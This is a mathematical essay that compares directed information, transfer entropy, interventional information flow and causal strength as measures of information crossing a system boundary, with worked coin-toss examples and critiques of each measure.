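I(Xⁿ→Yⁿ) = Σᵢ I(Xⁱ; Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹)

with i running from 1 to n. Each term is the number of bits that X's sequence so far gives about Y's present symbol, for someone who already knows Y's past. The notebook *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021) lists the differences from the earlier measures. Directed information is a sum, so it keeps growing with time even when nothing about the process changes, and the history in its terms grows too. It also counts what X's present symbol tells about Y's present symbol, which Marko and Schreiber both left out.

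Massey needed directed information because mutual information can overstate how much a channel carries when there is feedback, meaning that the sender sees what the receiver got. Permuter, Weissman and Goldsmith (2009), in *Finite State Channels With Time-Invariant Deterministic Feedback*, give an extreme case. A line flips each bit with probability one half, so the receiver gets pure noise. The sender sees each received bit and transmits it as the next input. Over 100 uses the inputs and outputs share 99 bits of mutual information, yet the line can't carry any message. All of the dependence runs from each output to the next input, and the directed information from input to output is zero because the past outputs already reveal every input.

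Mutual information across a boundary can suggest an inflow that isn't there. If an interior generates its own fair coin tosses and the environment returns each result one step later, the two sequences share nearly 1 bit per step, even though the environment gives the interior no new information.

Massey proved that directed information never exceeds mutual information, and that the two are equal exactly when there is no feedback. A further result concerns the message M that the sender wants to get across. Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, restates the condition it needs: the message affects each output only through the inputs so far and the past outputs. The proof then takes one line:

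I(M;Yⁿ) = Σᵢ I(M; Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹) ≤ Σᵢ I(M,Xⁱ; Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹) = Σᵢ I(Xⁱ; Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹) = I(Xⁿ→Yⁿ)

The inequality holds because learning the inputs as well as the message can't reduce an observer's information about the outputs, and the next equality uses the condition. So the receiver can't learn more about the message than the directed information, however the sender uses the feedback. If the channel is also memoryless, meaning that each output depends only on the present input, each term is at most I(Xᵢ;Yᵢ). That recovers Shannon's result that feedback doesn't raise the capacity of a memoryless channel.

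Massey had an upper bound on the capacity of channels with memory but no proof that a code could reach it. *The capacity of channels with feedback* (Mitter and Tatikonda, 2010) later proved a general coding theorem based on directed information. Permuter and colleagues studied a class of channels whose memory is a finite state that the inputs don't affect and whose initial state eventually stops mattering. They showed that the capacity of these channels is the largest directed information per use in the limit of long transmissions. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing the next input from the past inputs and outputs, so it measures the most information that could cross, which may be more than the amount that does.

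### The conservation law

The rule that connects the two directions needs one new piece of notation, causal conditioning, which Gerhard Kramer introduced in 1998. Ordinary conditioning on a sequence uses all of it, including the part that lies in the future of the step in question. Causal conditioning uses only what has appeared so far:

p(yⁿ‖xⁿ) = Πᵢ p(yᵢ | yⁱ⁻¹, xⁱ)

The double bar means conditioning on X only as it unfolds, and is unrelated to the one in relative entropy. Suppose X is a series of fair coin tosses and Y gives the result of each toss one step before it happens. Someone who has the whole of X can reconstruct all of Y except its last symbol, but someone who follows X as it unfolds has a full bit of uncertainty about every symbol of Y.

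Permuter and Zuaretz (2009), in *Multi-User Information Theory*, give a short proof of the law. Let X move first and Y second within each step. The probability of the whole exchange is then a product of two causally conditioned parts, one for X's moves and one for Y's:

p(xⁿ, yⁿ) = p(xⁿ‖yⁿ⁻¹) × p(yⁿ‖xⁿ)

Mutual information is the average of log₂ [ p(xⁿ,yⁿ) / ( p(xⁿ) p(yⁿ) ) ]. Substituting the product splits the logarithm in two. The average of log₂ [ p(yⁿ‖xⁿ) / p(yⁿ) ] is the directed information from X to Y. The average of log₂ [ p(xⁿ‖yⁿ⁻¹) / p(xⁿ) ] is Σᵢ I(Yⁱ⁻¹; Xᵢ | Xⁱ⁻¹), the directed information from Y to X with Y delayed by a step. Therefore

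I(Xⁿ;Yⁿ) = I(Xⁿ→Yⁿ) + I(Yⁿ⁻¹→Xⁿ)

A two-step exchange between an environment E and an interior V illustrates the law. At the first step, E₁ and V₁ are independent fair coin flips. At the second step, E₂ copies V₁ with a 10% chance of error. V₂ then records whether the environment has changed, and is 0 if E₂ equals E₁ and 1 otherwise.

The chain rule for mutual information breaks the total into one term for each pair of symbols, I(Eᵢ; Vⱼ | Eⁱ⁻¹, Vʲ⁻¹). Tsur and colleagues arrange such terms in a grid.

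| Bits | V₁ | V₂ |
|---|---|---|
| E₁ | 0 | 0.531 |
| E₂ | 0.531 | 0.469 |

The upper left entry is zero because the first two tosses are independent. For the upper right entry, V₂ is a fair coin toss to an observer who knows only V₁. An observer who also knows E₁ is wrong about V₂ only when the environment has made an error, so E₁ provides 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The lower left entry is the interior's influence on the environment, which is a copy with one error in ten and so is also 0.531 bits. The lower right entry is the remaining 0.469 bits about V₂, which E₂ provides to an observer who knows both first tosses.

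Directed information from environment to interior is the sum of the right-hand column and the upper left entry, 1 bit. The delayed backward term is the lower left entry, 0.531 bits. Their sum, 1.531 bits, equals the mutual information calculated directly. The interior's two bits have 2 bits of entropy, of which 0.469 bits, all about V₁, remain once E₁ and E₂ are known. Treating the mutual information as inward flow would overstate that flow by 53%.

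When there is no feedback, the backward term is zero and directed information equals mutual information. Bai recently proposed treating a language model as a channel with memory and feedback, because each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next, and using directed information from the prompt to the output to measure how much the context influences the text. But the prompt is complete before the first token appears and the output can't alter it, so by the chain rule Bai's sum equals the ordinary mutual information between prompt and output. The two would differ in a dialogue, where the user's next message depends on the model's last reply. Huang (2025), in *Directed Information γ-covering*, uses directed information between passages of text to decide which of them to keep in a model's context. Huang's version of the conservation law leaves out the delay on the backward term,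 so it holds only if symbols at the same position are independent given their common past.

### The same-instant term

The lower right entry of the grid is the awkward one. Amblard and Michel (2009), in *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes*, split every term of directed information into two:

I(Eⁱ; Vᵢ | Vⁱ⁻¹) = I(Eⁱ⁻¹; Vᵢ | Vⁱ⁻¹) + I(Eᵢ; Vᵢ | Eⁱ⁻¹, Vⁱ⁻¹)

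Directed information is the sum of transfer entropy with a full history and a same-instant term called instantaneous information exchange. In the two-step exchange, both terms are zero at the first moment. At the second, transfer entropy is 0.531 bits and instantaneous information exchange is 0.469 bits.

Tsur and colleagues describe a result for gamblers who bet on races with side information. The directed information from the side information to the race results, divided by the number of races, is the extra growth rate that the side information makes possible. A gambler who has seen V₁ and E₁ and bets on V₂ at even odds can achieve 0.531 doublings of the stake on average. If E₂ also arrives before betting closes, the gambler knows V₂ for certain and doubles the money. The same-instant term is the increase in growth rate from seeing E₂ before betting closes.

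The same-instant term has the same value whichever process comes first, so adding the two undelayed directed informations counts it twice. In the example, each directed information is 1 bit, and their sum exceeds the mutual information by the same-instant term, 0.469 bits. Marko stated that the two directed transinformations add up to Shannon's mutual information. Both use only the strict past, so this holds only when the same-instant term is zero.

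Observation cannot supply the missing direction either. In the account above, the environment's second bit came first and the interior reacted to it. But the interior could instead compute V₂ from the two first tosses, with one error in ten, and the environment could then set E₂ from V₂ and E₁ so that every combination of the four bits has the same probability as before. No amount of observational data can distinguish these two accounts. A single disturbance that strikes both sides at once also fits. Amblard and Michel make a similar point about linear models. A model in which two series affect each other within a step and a model in which only their noises are correlated can be converted into each other, so the choice between them is a convention.

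The same-instant term often arises because sampling is too slow. Suppose the environment tosses a coin every two milliseconds and holds the result until the next toss, and the interior copies the environment through a hole with a delay of one millisecond. Both are sampled every two milliseconds. If the samples fall just before each toss, the environment and the interior always hold the same bit, so the whole bit appears in the same-instant term and transfer entropy is zero. If the same system is sampled at the same rate but just after each toss, the interior still holds the previous bit, and the whole bit appears as transfer entropy.

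Like transfer entropy, Critch's infiltration score gives 1 bit per sample in one recording and 0 in the other. Critch's graph allows no arrows within a time step, so the same-instant term between the environment and the interior is zero in a system that fits the graph. A positive value in real data is therefore a warning that the time step is too long or that something outside the record affects both sides.

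A boundary score has to either assign the same-instant term to a direction or leave it out. Massey's formula counts all of it as infiltration when applied from the environment to the interior, and as exfiltration when applied the other way. Leaving it out hides any leak faster than the recording's time step. In a system of two processes, including the term gives an upper limit on the flow and omitting it gives a lower limit, provided the recorder keeps every value and loses only the order of events within each step. This is because dividing the steps more finely can only lower directed information that includes the term and can only raise directed information that omits it. The inward flow in the two-step exchange therefore lies between 0.531 and 1 bit, however finely the steps are divided. If the recorder had lumped both moments into one step, the limits would have been 0 and 1.531 bits.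 Tsur and colleagues note that the definition of directed information for continuous time builds on this by taking the lowest value over all ways of dividing up the period. It seems best to report the same-instant term separately, since it measures how much of the crossing the recording leaves without a direction.

### A many-step infiltration score

Directed information between the environment and the interior makes no exception for perceptions. The missing ingredient is the passive boundary, and causal conditioning provides a way to include it. Conditioning every term on what P has shown so far gives a score for a whole period:

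I(Eⁿ→(V,A)ⁿ ‖ Pⁿ) = Σᵢ I(Eⁱ; Vᵢ,Aᵢ | Vⁱ⁻¹, Aⁱ⁻¹, Pⁱ)

This score is the directed information from the environment E to the interior and active boundary, causally conditioned on the passive boundary P. By a chain rule that Tsur and colleagues attribute to Kramer, the directed information from P and E together equals the directed information from P alone plus this score. Suppose P shows the interior one fresh coin toss per step, a hole in the boundary lets in a different toss with one error in ten, and the interior records both. P and E together then supply 1.531 bits per step, of which 1 arrives through P and 0.531 through the hole.

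The formula conditions on the present value of P, which raises the same-instant problem again. If a signal can go from E to P to V within one time step, the formula needs the present P to count the signal as perception; with only P's past, it would count the whole signal as infiltration. But P may also respond within the step to what the system does. Suppose A and E are independent coin tosses at each step, and P immediately registers whether they match. E has no influence on A, but P is a collider, so conditioning on its present value gives a false infiltration score of 1 bit per step. Amblard and Michel define the measure both with and without a delay on the third process, here P. For a boundary, the delayed version is safer when perception takes at least one time step.

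The delayed version still contains a same-instant term between the environment and the system. Amblard and Michel worked out an example with three linear Gaussian processes. When one process does not influence another and the past of the third is known, the directed information between the first two is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between their noises. A correlation of 0.6 gives 0.322 bits per step without any influence from one to the other.

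To compare the score with Critch's, drop the same-instant term too, so that only values from time t or earlier help to predict the next V and A. The many-step score is then the sum over t of

I(E₀…Eₜ; Vₜ₊₁,Aₜ₊₁ | V₀…Vₜ, A₀…Aₜ, P₀…Pₜ)

Critch's infiltration, added up over time, is the same sum with the histories replaced by the values at time t. When the state of the world is complete, infiltration is never smaller than its long-history counterpart, so the total that uses histories can't exceed the total that uses only the values at time t.

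| Leak from the environment into the interior | One-step score | Many-step score, delayed |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh toss enters one step after it happens | 1 bit per step | 1 bit per step |
| A toss that P showed earlier enters after P has dropped it | 1 bit per step | 0 |
| One toss, made once, enters every second step, and the interior erases it in between | 1 bit every second step | 1 bit in total |
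| A fresh toss spends two steps in a passage outside the record, then enters | 0 | 1 bit per step |
| A fresh toss enters within the same time step | 0 | 0 |

In the third case a clock in the active boundary can open the hole, and P shows nothing. Over 100 steps the one-step score adds up to 50 bits. The many-step score stops at 1 bit, because after the first entry an observer with a memory knows the toss and can predict the later entries. The one-step score is the better measure of how often the boundary failed, while the many-step score is the better measure of how much new information the interior received.

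In the fourth case the order reverses, and the many-step score is higher. Suppose the tosses are independent and the interior's next bit is the toss that the recorded environment showed two steps earlier. The environment's present bit doesn't help predict the interior, so the one-step score is zero, even though everything the interior holds came in through the hole. The many-step score includes the environment's earlier tosses, so it detects the leak. Critch's E would include the passage the toss travels through, and the one-step score would then also be 1 bit. Real recordings leave things out, and that alone can make the one-step score miss a leak delayed by more than one time step. If the probabilities are accurate and the many-step score is higher, the recorded variables can't be the complete state of the world, because with a complete state the many-step score can't exceed the one-step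 score.

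## What changes when flow is defined by intervening instead of observing?

Every score so far is calculated from the probabilities of events in an undisturbed system. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, argued that such a score can't measure a flow, because two parts of a system can share information from a common past without any passing between them. They compared the problem to tracing a river, where hydrologists add a dye or radioactive substance that the river doesn't normally contain and look for it downstream. An experimenter could likewise inject random noise into one part of a system and look for it in the others. The noise is unrelated to the rest of the system, so any part that shares information with it must have received that information from the injection.

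Ay and Polani point out a limit to the comparison. A little dye shows how the undisturbed river flows because quantities of water add up, but quantities of information don't. In the exclusive-or example, two coin tosses each give 0 bits about the target but together give 1 bit. Injecting noise at one point therefore doesn't reveal how much information was flowing before. Ay and Polani wanted to know the flow in the undisturbed system, so they calculated it from interventions on a causal graph.

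Directed information is already partly interventional. It is the average of log₂ [ p(yⁿ‖xⁿ) / p(yⁿ) ], and if no unrecorded variable drives both processes, the numerator is the distribution of Y when X is set by intervention. Tsur and colleagues show that the average gap between conditioning on X and setting X equals the delayed backward term in the conservation law. In the two-step exchange between environment and interior, that gap was 0.531 bits. But the denominator is still the distribution of Y without intervention. Ay and Polani use interventions in both the numerator and the denominator.

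### Causal independence and one-way separation

Two variables are independent if learning one doesn't change the odds of the other. Ay and Polani call Y causally independent of X if *setting* X doesn't change the odds of Y. Meanwhile the experimenter may hold a third set of variables, S, at chosen values, which they call imposing S. The condition is that, for every x and s,

p(y | do(x,s)) = Σ p(x′ | do(s)) p(y | do(x′,s))

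where the sum runs over the source's possible values x′. The right side is Y's average response to the source, so the equation holds only if Y responds in the same way to every value of X. Unlike a conditional probability, an interventional probability exists even for combinations of values that never occur naturally, because it comes from the mechanisms. Causal independence also has a direction. A lamp that follows a coin toss depends causally on the toss, but the toss is causally independent of the lamp.

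The matching idea for graphs is one-way separation, which Ay and Polani call ud-separation. S separates Y from X one way if every path along the arrows from X to Y passes through S. Judea Pearl's d-separation, the usual test for reading independence off a graph, is stricter because S must also block connections through common causes.

Ay and Polani proved that S separates Y from X one way exactly when Y is causally independent of X, imposing S, for every possible choice of mechanisms on the graph. If S cuts every directed path from X to Y, no change in X can reach the mechanisms that produce Y. If some path avoids S, suppose each variable on it copies the one before and every other variable is set by a coin toss. Intervening on X then changes Y. Niemiro (2024), in *Probabilistic and Graphical Models of Causality*, extends the first direction, from separation to independence, to graphs with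 loops.

The theorem suits boundaries well because, in Critch's graph, every directed path from the environment to a later state of the interior runs through the passive boundary. The passive boundary at the moments in between is therefore enough, alone, to separate the two in that direction. It doesn't d-separate them, because an earlier action may have affected both and left them correlated.

### The formula

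Information flow measures how far a system departs from causal independence:

I(X→Y | do(S)) = Σ p(s) p(x | do(s)) p(y | do(x,s)) log₂ [ p(y | do(x,s)) / Σ p(x′ | do(s)) p(y | do(x′,s)) ]

The first factor, p(s), weights each imposed setting by how often it occurs without intervention. The second, p(x|do(s)), is the distribution of the source X after someone sets S to s. If S is correlated with X but doesn't affect it, setting S leaves X as uncertain as before. The third, p(y|do(x,s)), is the response of the target Y when someone sets both X and S. The logarithm compares this response with the average response over all values of X. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) describes the result, for a given s, as the mutual information between X and Y when someone sets S to s and draws X at random from p(x|do(s)).

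If S is empty, the flow is the total causal effect of X on Y by every route. If S contains every other variable, the flow is the direct effect. The flow between the two lamps that follow one coin toss is 0 in both directions. In a single Markov chain, intervening gives the same result as observing, so the flow from past to future equals the ordinary mutual information.

Causal independence always gives a flow of zero. Zero flow implies causal independence only if every value of the source and of the imposed variables has nonzero probability. Ay and Polani state this requirement only for the imposed variables, but it must also hold for the source, since a source that never changes has zero flow even when a perfect wire connects it to the target.

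In Ay and Polani's diamond example, the flow is positive where correlation is zero. Two bits, L and R, both copy a fair coin toss W, and Z is 1 if L and R differ and 0 otherwise. L and R never differ, so Z is always 0 and W gives no information about it, whether or not an observer knows R. If an experimenter sets R to 0, W is still a fair coin and L still copies it, so Z equals W. If the experimenter sets R to 1, Z is the opposite of W. In both cases, the flow from W to Z is 1 bit. Without an intervention on R, the flow is 0 because the effects of W through L and R cancel.

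Imposing a variable can raise a flow by breaking a coincidence that hid an influence, or lower it by blocking a route. In Ay and Polani's channel-splitting example, the target copies one of the source's two bits directly and gets the other through an intermediate variable. If the bits are independent fair coins, the total flow is 2 bits, and imposing the intermediate variable reduces it to 1 bit. Ay and Polani connect these effects to synergy, since conditioning on a variable can likewise raise or lower mutual information.

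Subtracting the direct flow from the total doesn't reliably give the indirect flow. If the source's two bits are copies of a single fair toss, the total and direct flows are both 1 bit, so the difference is 0, although the intermediate variable passes on a full bit.

### Identical data, different mechanisms

Ay and Polani's most important example for boundaries is a pair of systems that produce the same data. Two bits, X and Y, start as either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, with equal probability. In the first system, each bit copies the other at every step. In the second, each bit inverts itself and the two never interact. A recording of either system shows two alternating bits that are always opposite. Transfer entropy from Y to X is 0 in both, because X's past predicts its next value.

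We calculate the flow from Y to X by imposing the present value of X, which leaves the present Y still equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the first system, the next X copies the present Y, so the flow is 1 bit. In the second, the next X depends only on the imposed value, so the flow is 0.

Ay and Polani write this flow with the whole past of X imposed, but after the first step this doesn't give the 1 bit they report for the swap. In the swap, Y's present value is a copy of X's previous value, so imposing X's past also fixes Y. The source, Y, then can't vary, and the flow is 0. Imposing only X's present value gives 1 bit.

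An interior that alternates between activity and rest in step with day and night raises the same problem. The interior might be driven by light entering through a hole in the boundary, or by an inner clock. Infiltration is 0 in both cases, since whether it is day can already be inferred from the interior's present state. If the history is equally likely to begin by day or by night, the causal information flow from the environment is 1 bit when light drives the interior and 0 when the clock does.

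*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) compares causal information flow with transfer entropy on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and update together according to their own values and their neighbours'. Under the rule used, moving patterns called gliders cross a repeating background. The information flow from a cell's left neighbour, with the values of the cell itself and its right neighbour set by intervention, averaged 0.523 bits. Transfer entropy from the same neighbour, with 16 steps of history, was 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits after also conditioning on the right neighbour.

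In the background, a cell's long past predicts its next value almost perfectly, so transfer entropy is close to zero. But changing a neighbour would still change the cell, and the flow there is about as large as in the gliders. Transfer entropy also gives a false signal from a cell two places away, which is too far to have any influence within one step, while the flow from that cell is 0. Lizier and Prokopenko think transfer entropy measures prediction, flow measures effect, and researchers need both.

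Infiltration may be closer to the flow than it appears from these numbers. When Lizier and Prokopenko shortened the history to one step and conditioned on the right neighbour, transfer entropy was 0.521 bits, almost the same as the flow. Infiltration also conditions on one step of history and on the target's other causes. Infiltration and flow can still differ by a full bit, as they do when daylight drives the interior.

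### Which variables to impose at a boundary

To count only direct influence, Lizier and Prokopenko recommend imposing at least all of the target's other direct causes, including its own past if that is one of them. For an inward crossing in Critch's graph, these are the present interior and both parts of the boundary:

Flowₜ = I(Eₜ → (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) | do(Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ))

Infiltration conditions on the same three variables. Critch's graph has no arrows within a time step, so setting V, A and P at time t can't change E at time t, and p(e|do(v,a,p)) is simply p(e). The two scores therefore differ only in that infiltration weights the environment's states by p(e|v,a,p), their probabilities for an observer who knows the system's state, while the flow weights them by p(e). Niemiro derives the same contrast for two interacting processes.

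The two scores agree when the environment is independent of the system's present state, as with a fresh coin toss. They disagree completely for the environment's permanent coin, which P copies and V also copies through a hole. Infiltration is zero despite the hole, because observing P reveals the coin. But imposing P leaves the coin as uncertain as before, so the flow is 1 bit.

In Niemiro's example, which falls between these extremes, a source bit keeps its value with one probability and a target copies it with another. As both probabilities rise from 0.9 to 0.99, the flow from source to target rises from 0.53 to 0.92 bits, but the one-step conditional mutual information falls from 0.33 to 0.11 bits. In Krakauer and colleagues' two-unit system, transfer entropy fell as the environment became more predictable, but the flow is 0.87 bits whether the environment is random or tends to keep its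 value.

The flow can also be smaller than the infiltration. Suppose P is 1 half the time, E is a fair coin when P is 1 and always 0 when P is 0, and V copies E through a hole that opens only when P is 1. The infiltration is 0.5 bits. The flow is 0.41 bits, because it uses E's overall probability of being 1, which is 1/4, even when the hole is open.

With nothing imposed, the one-step flow from E still counts only direct influence, because no other variable can relay the signal within a step. But it averages over the system's states before comparing responses, so it can miss influence that crosses the boundary. For example, if P is a fair coin and the interior's next bit records whether P matches a fresh toss in E, the flow is 0 bits with nothing imposed and 1 bit with P imposed.

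Over longer spans, imposing P also blocks the legitimate route. Suppose, as in channel splitting, that the environment tosses two coins. One result enters the interior at once through a hole and stays there, while the other appears in P and enters the interior a step later. With nothing imposed, the flow from the environment to the interior over two steps is 2 bits, one from perception and one from the leak. Imposing P at the intermediate step leaves only the leaked bit. Imposing the interior at that step as well would leave 0 bits, because it would overwrite the leaked result.

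Imposing earlier values can also hide a leak. If the environment copies the system's last action and returns it to the interior through a hole, imposing the past actions also fixes the environment, and the flow is 0, as in the swap. For a one-step score, it is therefore best to impose only the present V, A and P. The outward version is the flow from Vₜ to (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁), imposing Aₜ, Pₜ and Eₜ.

### Objections to the measure

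Niemiro disputes Ay and Polani's definition of causal independence. In Niemiro's example, trains leave two towns towards each other on a line with two tracks. The first town tells the second which track is free, so the trains never collide. If someone sets the second train's track by hand, the trains collide half the time, whichever track they pick. By Ay and Polani's definition, collisions are causally independent of the second train's track, because both choices give the same odds. Niemiro would compare those odds with the odds without intervention and conclude that the track does have an effect.

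Niemiro also tried building this comparison into the formula, but the result can exceed the information the outcome can hold. If one pair of trains in a thousand collides when nobody intervenes, the revised score is almost 4 bits, although a yes-or-no outcome can hold at most 1 bit. Niemiro concluded that intervention and information theory are difficult to reconcile.

The objection is weaker for a boundary. In the train example, imposing the first train's track doesn't help because it also determines the second train's track. In Critch's graph, however, P can't determine E within a step. Suppose P and E always disagree because of an earlier common cause, and the interior records whether they match. Imposing P then leaves E free to vary, and the flow is 1 bit.

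According to *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), the formula also can't measure what Pearl called the natural direct effect, which is the effect of changing a source while an intermediate variable keeps the value it would have had without the change. The formula instead imposes a chosen value on the intermediate variable. Janzing and colleagues raise further objections when they propose their own measure, causal strength.

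### Ay's revision

Ay later moved away from intervention, giving two reasons in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2021). An intervention disturbs the system, so it is unclear how well the result describes flows in the undisturbed system. Interventional flows also don't obey a chain rule, so the flows from several sources needn't add up to the information the sources provide together.

The revision uses ordinary conditioning but changes what it conditions on. Suppose Z copies a fair coin toss Y, and X matches Y nine times in ten but affects neither Y nor Z. Ordinary information theory still attributes 0.531 bits of Z's 1 bit to X and the remaining 0.469 to Y given X. The error comes from p(z|x), which averages over the values of Y that tend to accompany x. Ay calls p(z|x) a ghost channel because it resembles a nonexistent mechanism that turns X into Z.

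Ay solves this by grouping all values of X that give the same probabilities for Z whatever Y is. The observer then conditions on the group instead of the exact value. In this example all values of X belong to one group, so X's share is 0 and Y's share is 1 bit. In general, X's share on its own is never larger than the mutual information I(X;Z), and Y's share given X is never smaller than I(Y;Z|X). The two shares add up to I(X,Y;Z), the information the inputs together provide about Z.

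This measure can be used without intervening, but it requires knowing the mechanism, because the groups depend on how Z would respond to combinations that may never occur. Like the interventional flow, it gives 1 bit for the swap and 0 for the bits that invert themselves.

With three or more separate inputs, simple grouping no longer guarantees a chain rule. Ay offers two repairs that can give very different results. When the output is a sum of several numbers, one repair gives the ordinary conditional mutual information and the other gives 0 for any set of inputs that leaves one out. A boundary score can avoid this choice by treating V, A and P together as one input and E as the other.

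The grouping causes two problems at a boundary. In the earlier example, the environment holds a permanent coin and a hole lets V copy it. If the target is only the next V, the revised score is 1 bit, because the mechanism depends only on E. But in the four-bit system A copies V, and infiltration's target includes the next A. The mechanism then also depends on V, which already holds the coin, so conditioning on V determines E and the score falls to 0.

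The score can also jump when a mechanism changes slightly. Ay gives an example in which Z usually copies Y but copies X with a small probability ε. X's share is 0 when ε is 0, but for any positive ε it is the full mutual information between X and Z. The score also jumps if the interior usually copies the permanent coin through the hole but copies P instead one time in a hundred. With only the next V as the target, Ay's score falls from 1 bit to 0, while the interventional flow falls only to 0.96 bits.

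## What does causal strength measure, and why do its authors reject the other three?

Janzing and colleagues intervene on the arrows between variables, whereas Ay and Polani intervene on the variables themselves. A causal graph, together with the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes, determines the effect of every intervention. But anyone who draws a graph of a real system has to decide which influences are weak enough to leave out, and that requires a measure of each arrow's strength. The same question arises for boundaries, because Critch's graph leaves out four arrows.

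### Cutting a wire

Each variable can be thought of as an electronic device, and each arrow as a wire that carries one device's full state to another. To find the strength of the wire from X to Y, an attacker cuts it. Y still needs an input, and the attacker can see only what passes along this one wire, so the natural choice is to feed the open end an independent random draw from X's overall distribution. Y then receives signals with the right frequencies, but they are unrelated to X's actual value or to anything else in the system. X keeps its value, and its other wires still carry it.

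If Z is Y's other direct cause, Y's response after the cut is

p_cut(y|z) = Σ p(x′) p(y|x′,z)

where the sum runs over the values x′ that the attacker might draw. Causal strength is the relative entropy between the original system and the cut one. The cut changes nothing except how Y responds to its causes, so the other factors cancel and leave

C(X→Y) = Σ p(x,y,z) log₂ [ p(y|x,z) / p_cut(y|z) ]

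Alice and Bob's telephone line, which reverses one toss in ten, has no Z. After the cut, Bob hears a coin toss unrelated to Alice's, and the formula gives 0.531 bits, the same as the mutual information.

In other systems, causal strength differs from the amount of information Y receives. Suppose Z is a fair coin toss, X is an exact copy of Z, and Y is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two. Y is then always 0, so it carries no information. If an attacker cut the wire from X, Y would be 0 or 1 with equal odds, so the causal strength is 1 bit. This measures how quickly an observer could rule out that the wire had been cut.

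When several wires are cut at once, a separate attacker feeds each open end, and the attackers don't communicate. In 2007 Nihat Ay and David Krakauer proposed a measure that agrees with causal strength for a single wire but lets the attackers coordinate, so that the inputs keep their usual relation. With the XOR gate, two coordinated attackers would feed the same bit to both open ends, so the gate would still output 0 every time. The two wires together would then have zero strength, although each alone has a strength of 1 bit.

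### Five postulates

Janzing and colleagues listed five properties, P0 to P4, that a measure of arrow strength should have, and proved that their definition has them.

P0 requires that removing arrows with zero strength leaves a graph that still fits the system's statistics under the causal Markov condition. Otherwise, a researcher who used the measure to simplify a graph could delete an arrow needed to fit the data.

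P1 fixes the scale by requiring that, if the whole graph is a single arrow from X to Y, the arrow's strength equals the mutual information I(X;Y). With no common cause and no influence from Y to X, the arrow produces all of the dependence between them. Janzing and colleagues considered using channel capacity instead, but they wanted to measure the influence X has under its actual distribution, rather than the maximum it could have under another.

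P2, locality, requires the strength of the arrow from X to Y to depend only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes. Given these, it doesn't matter what caused X, whether one of Y's causes influences another, or what Y affects later. If the strength also changed with the mechanism that produces X, it would partly measure what flows into X.

Under P3, the strength of the arrow from X to Y is at least the conditional mutual information between X and Y given Y's other direct causes. Once those causes are known, only the arrow can make X and Y dependent, so it can't be weaker than that dependence. It can be stronger, because a close relation between X and the other causes can hide the arrow's effect.

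P4, called heredity, is the requirement that if a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every arrow in it. The reverse doesn't hold, because when several wires carry the same bit to a majority vote, each wire can have zero strength even though the set's strength is nonzero.

Janzing and colleagues do not claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy these postulates or that the list is complete, and they say the right measure may depend on its purpose. A measure that fails one of the postulates is therefore a poor measure of *arrow strength* but may still be a good measure of something else.

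### Where the other measures fail

Transfer entropy fails on the swap, where X and Y copy each other at every step. The only direct cause of Y's next value is the present X. By P2 nothing else affects the strength of this arrow, so it must be the same as in a graph with only these two variables, which by P1 is 1 bit. Transfer entropy gives 0, and so does directed information, which also conditions on Y's past. Janzing and colleagues concede that the example is somewhat unfair, since no amount of observation can distinguish the swap from two bits that invert themselves. But when the copying is slightly faulty, the data do distinguish the two, and transfer entropy is still too low.

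Ordinary conditional mutual information fails for the same reason, and so does infiltration. If P shows the environment's permanent coin and the interior also copies that coin through a hole, P1 and P2 require 1 bit, because the environment is the only direct cause of the interior's next value, but infiltration is 0.

Interventional flow passes both of these tests, so the objection to it relies on a different system. Let Z be a fair coin toss, let X copy Z with a 10% chance of error, and let Y be the XOR of X and Z. To measure the strength of the arrow from X to Y, an experimenter can either leave Z alone or set its value.

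If the experimenter imposes nothing, Z is still a fair coin whatever value X takes, so Y is 0 or 1 with equal odds and the flow is 0. But an observer who knows Z and then learns X can determine Y, gaining 0.469 bits about it on average. P3 requires a strength of at least that much, so the flow violates it. The flow also violates P0, because a graph without the arrow from X to Y would make them independent once Z is known, and they aren't.

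If the experimenter instead imposes Z, X still follows the imposed value nine times in ten, because Z causes X, and the flow is 0.469 bits. If X were the original toss and Z the faulty copy, every combination of values would have the same probability as before, and the gate would respond in the same way. But imposing Z would no longer affect X, which would remain a fair coin, and the flow would be 1 bit. The flow along the wire from X to the gate therefore depends on whether Z causes X or X causes Z, which violates P2.

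Janzing and colleagues found it just as unsatisfactory that, when Z causes X, the flow shrinks as X copies Z more accurately. The flow is 0.081 bits when one copy in a hundred is wrong and 0 when the copying is perfect. Yet the gate then outputs 0 for both values of Z only because X is wired to it.

| Measure | System | Value | What the postulates require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | Swap | 0 | 1 bit (P1 and P2) |
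| Directed information, per step | Swap | 0 | 1 bit (P1 and P2) |
| Interventional flow, nothing imposed | XOR of a bit and its faulty copy | 0 | At least 0.469 bits (P3), and not 0 (P0) |
| Interventional flow, Z imposed | The same, with Z causing X | 0.469 bits | The same value whichever bit is the copy (P2) |
| Interventional flow, Z imposed | The same, with X causing Z | 1 bit | The same value whichever bit is the copy (P2) |

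Causal strength is 1 bit in every row.

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, a later paper by Janzing and other colleagues, adds the related objection that if the imposed variables are chosen from the graph, an arrow of negligible strength can determine the whole result. Suppose the rule is to impose whatever directly causes the source, and let Y be the XOR of two fair coins, X and Z. If Z has even a faint influence on X, the rule imposes Z and the flow from X to Y is almost 1 bit. Without that influence, the rule imposes nothing and the flow is 0.

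Most of these objections have little bearing on a one-step flow at a boundary. In Critch's graph, the present P and E can't cause each other, so the score can't depend on which of them produced the other. Always imposing V, A and P, whatever arrows the graph contains, also avoids the jump. But the flow can still fall below the limit in P3, and comparing the formulas shows when.

### Ignoring an arrow and cutting it

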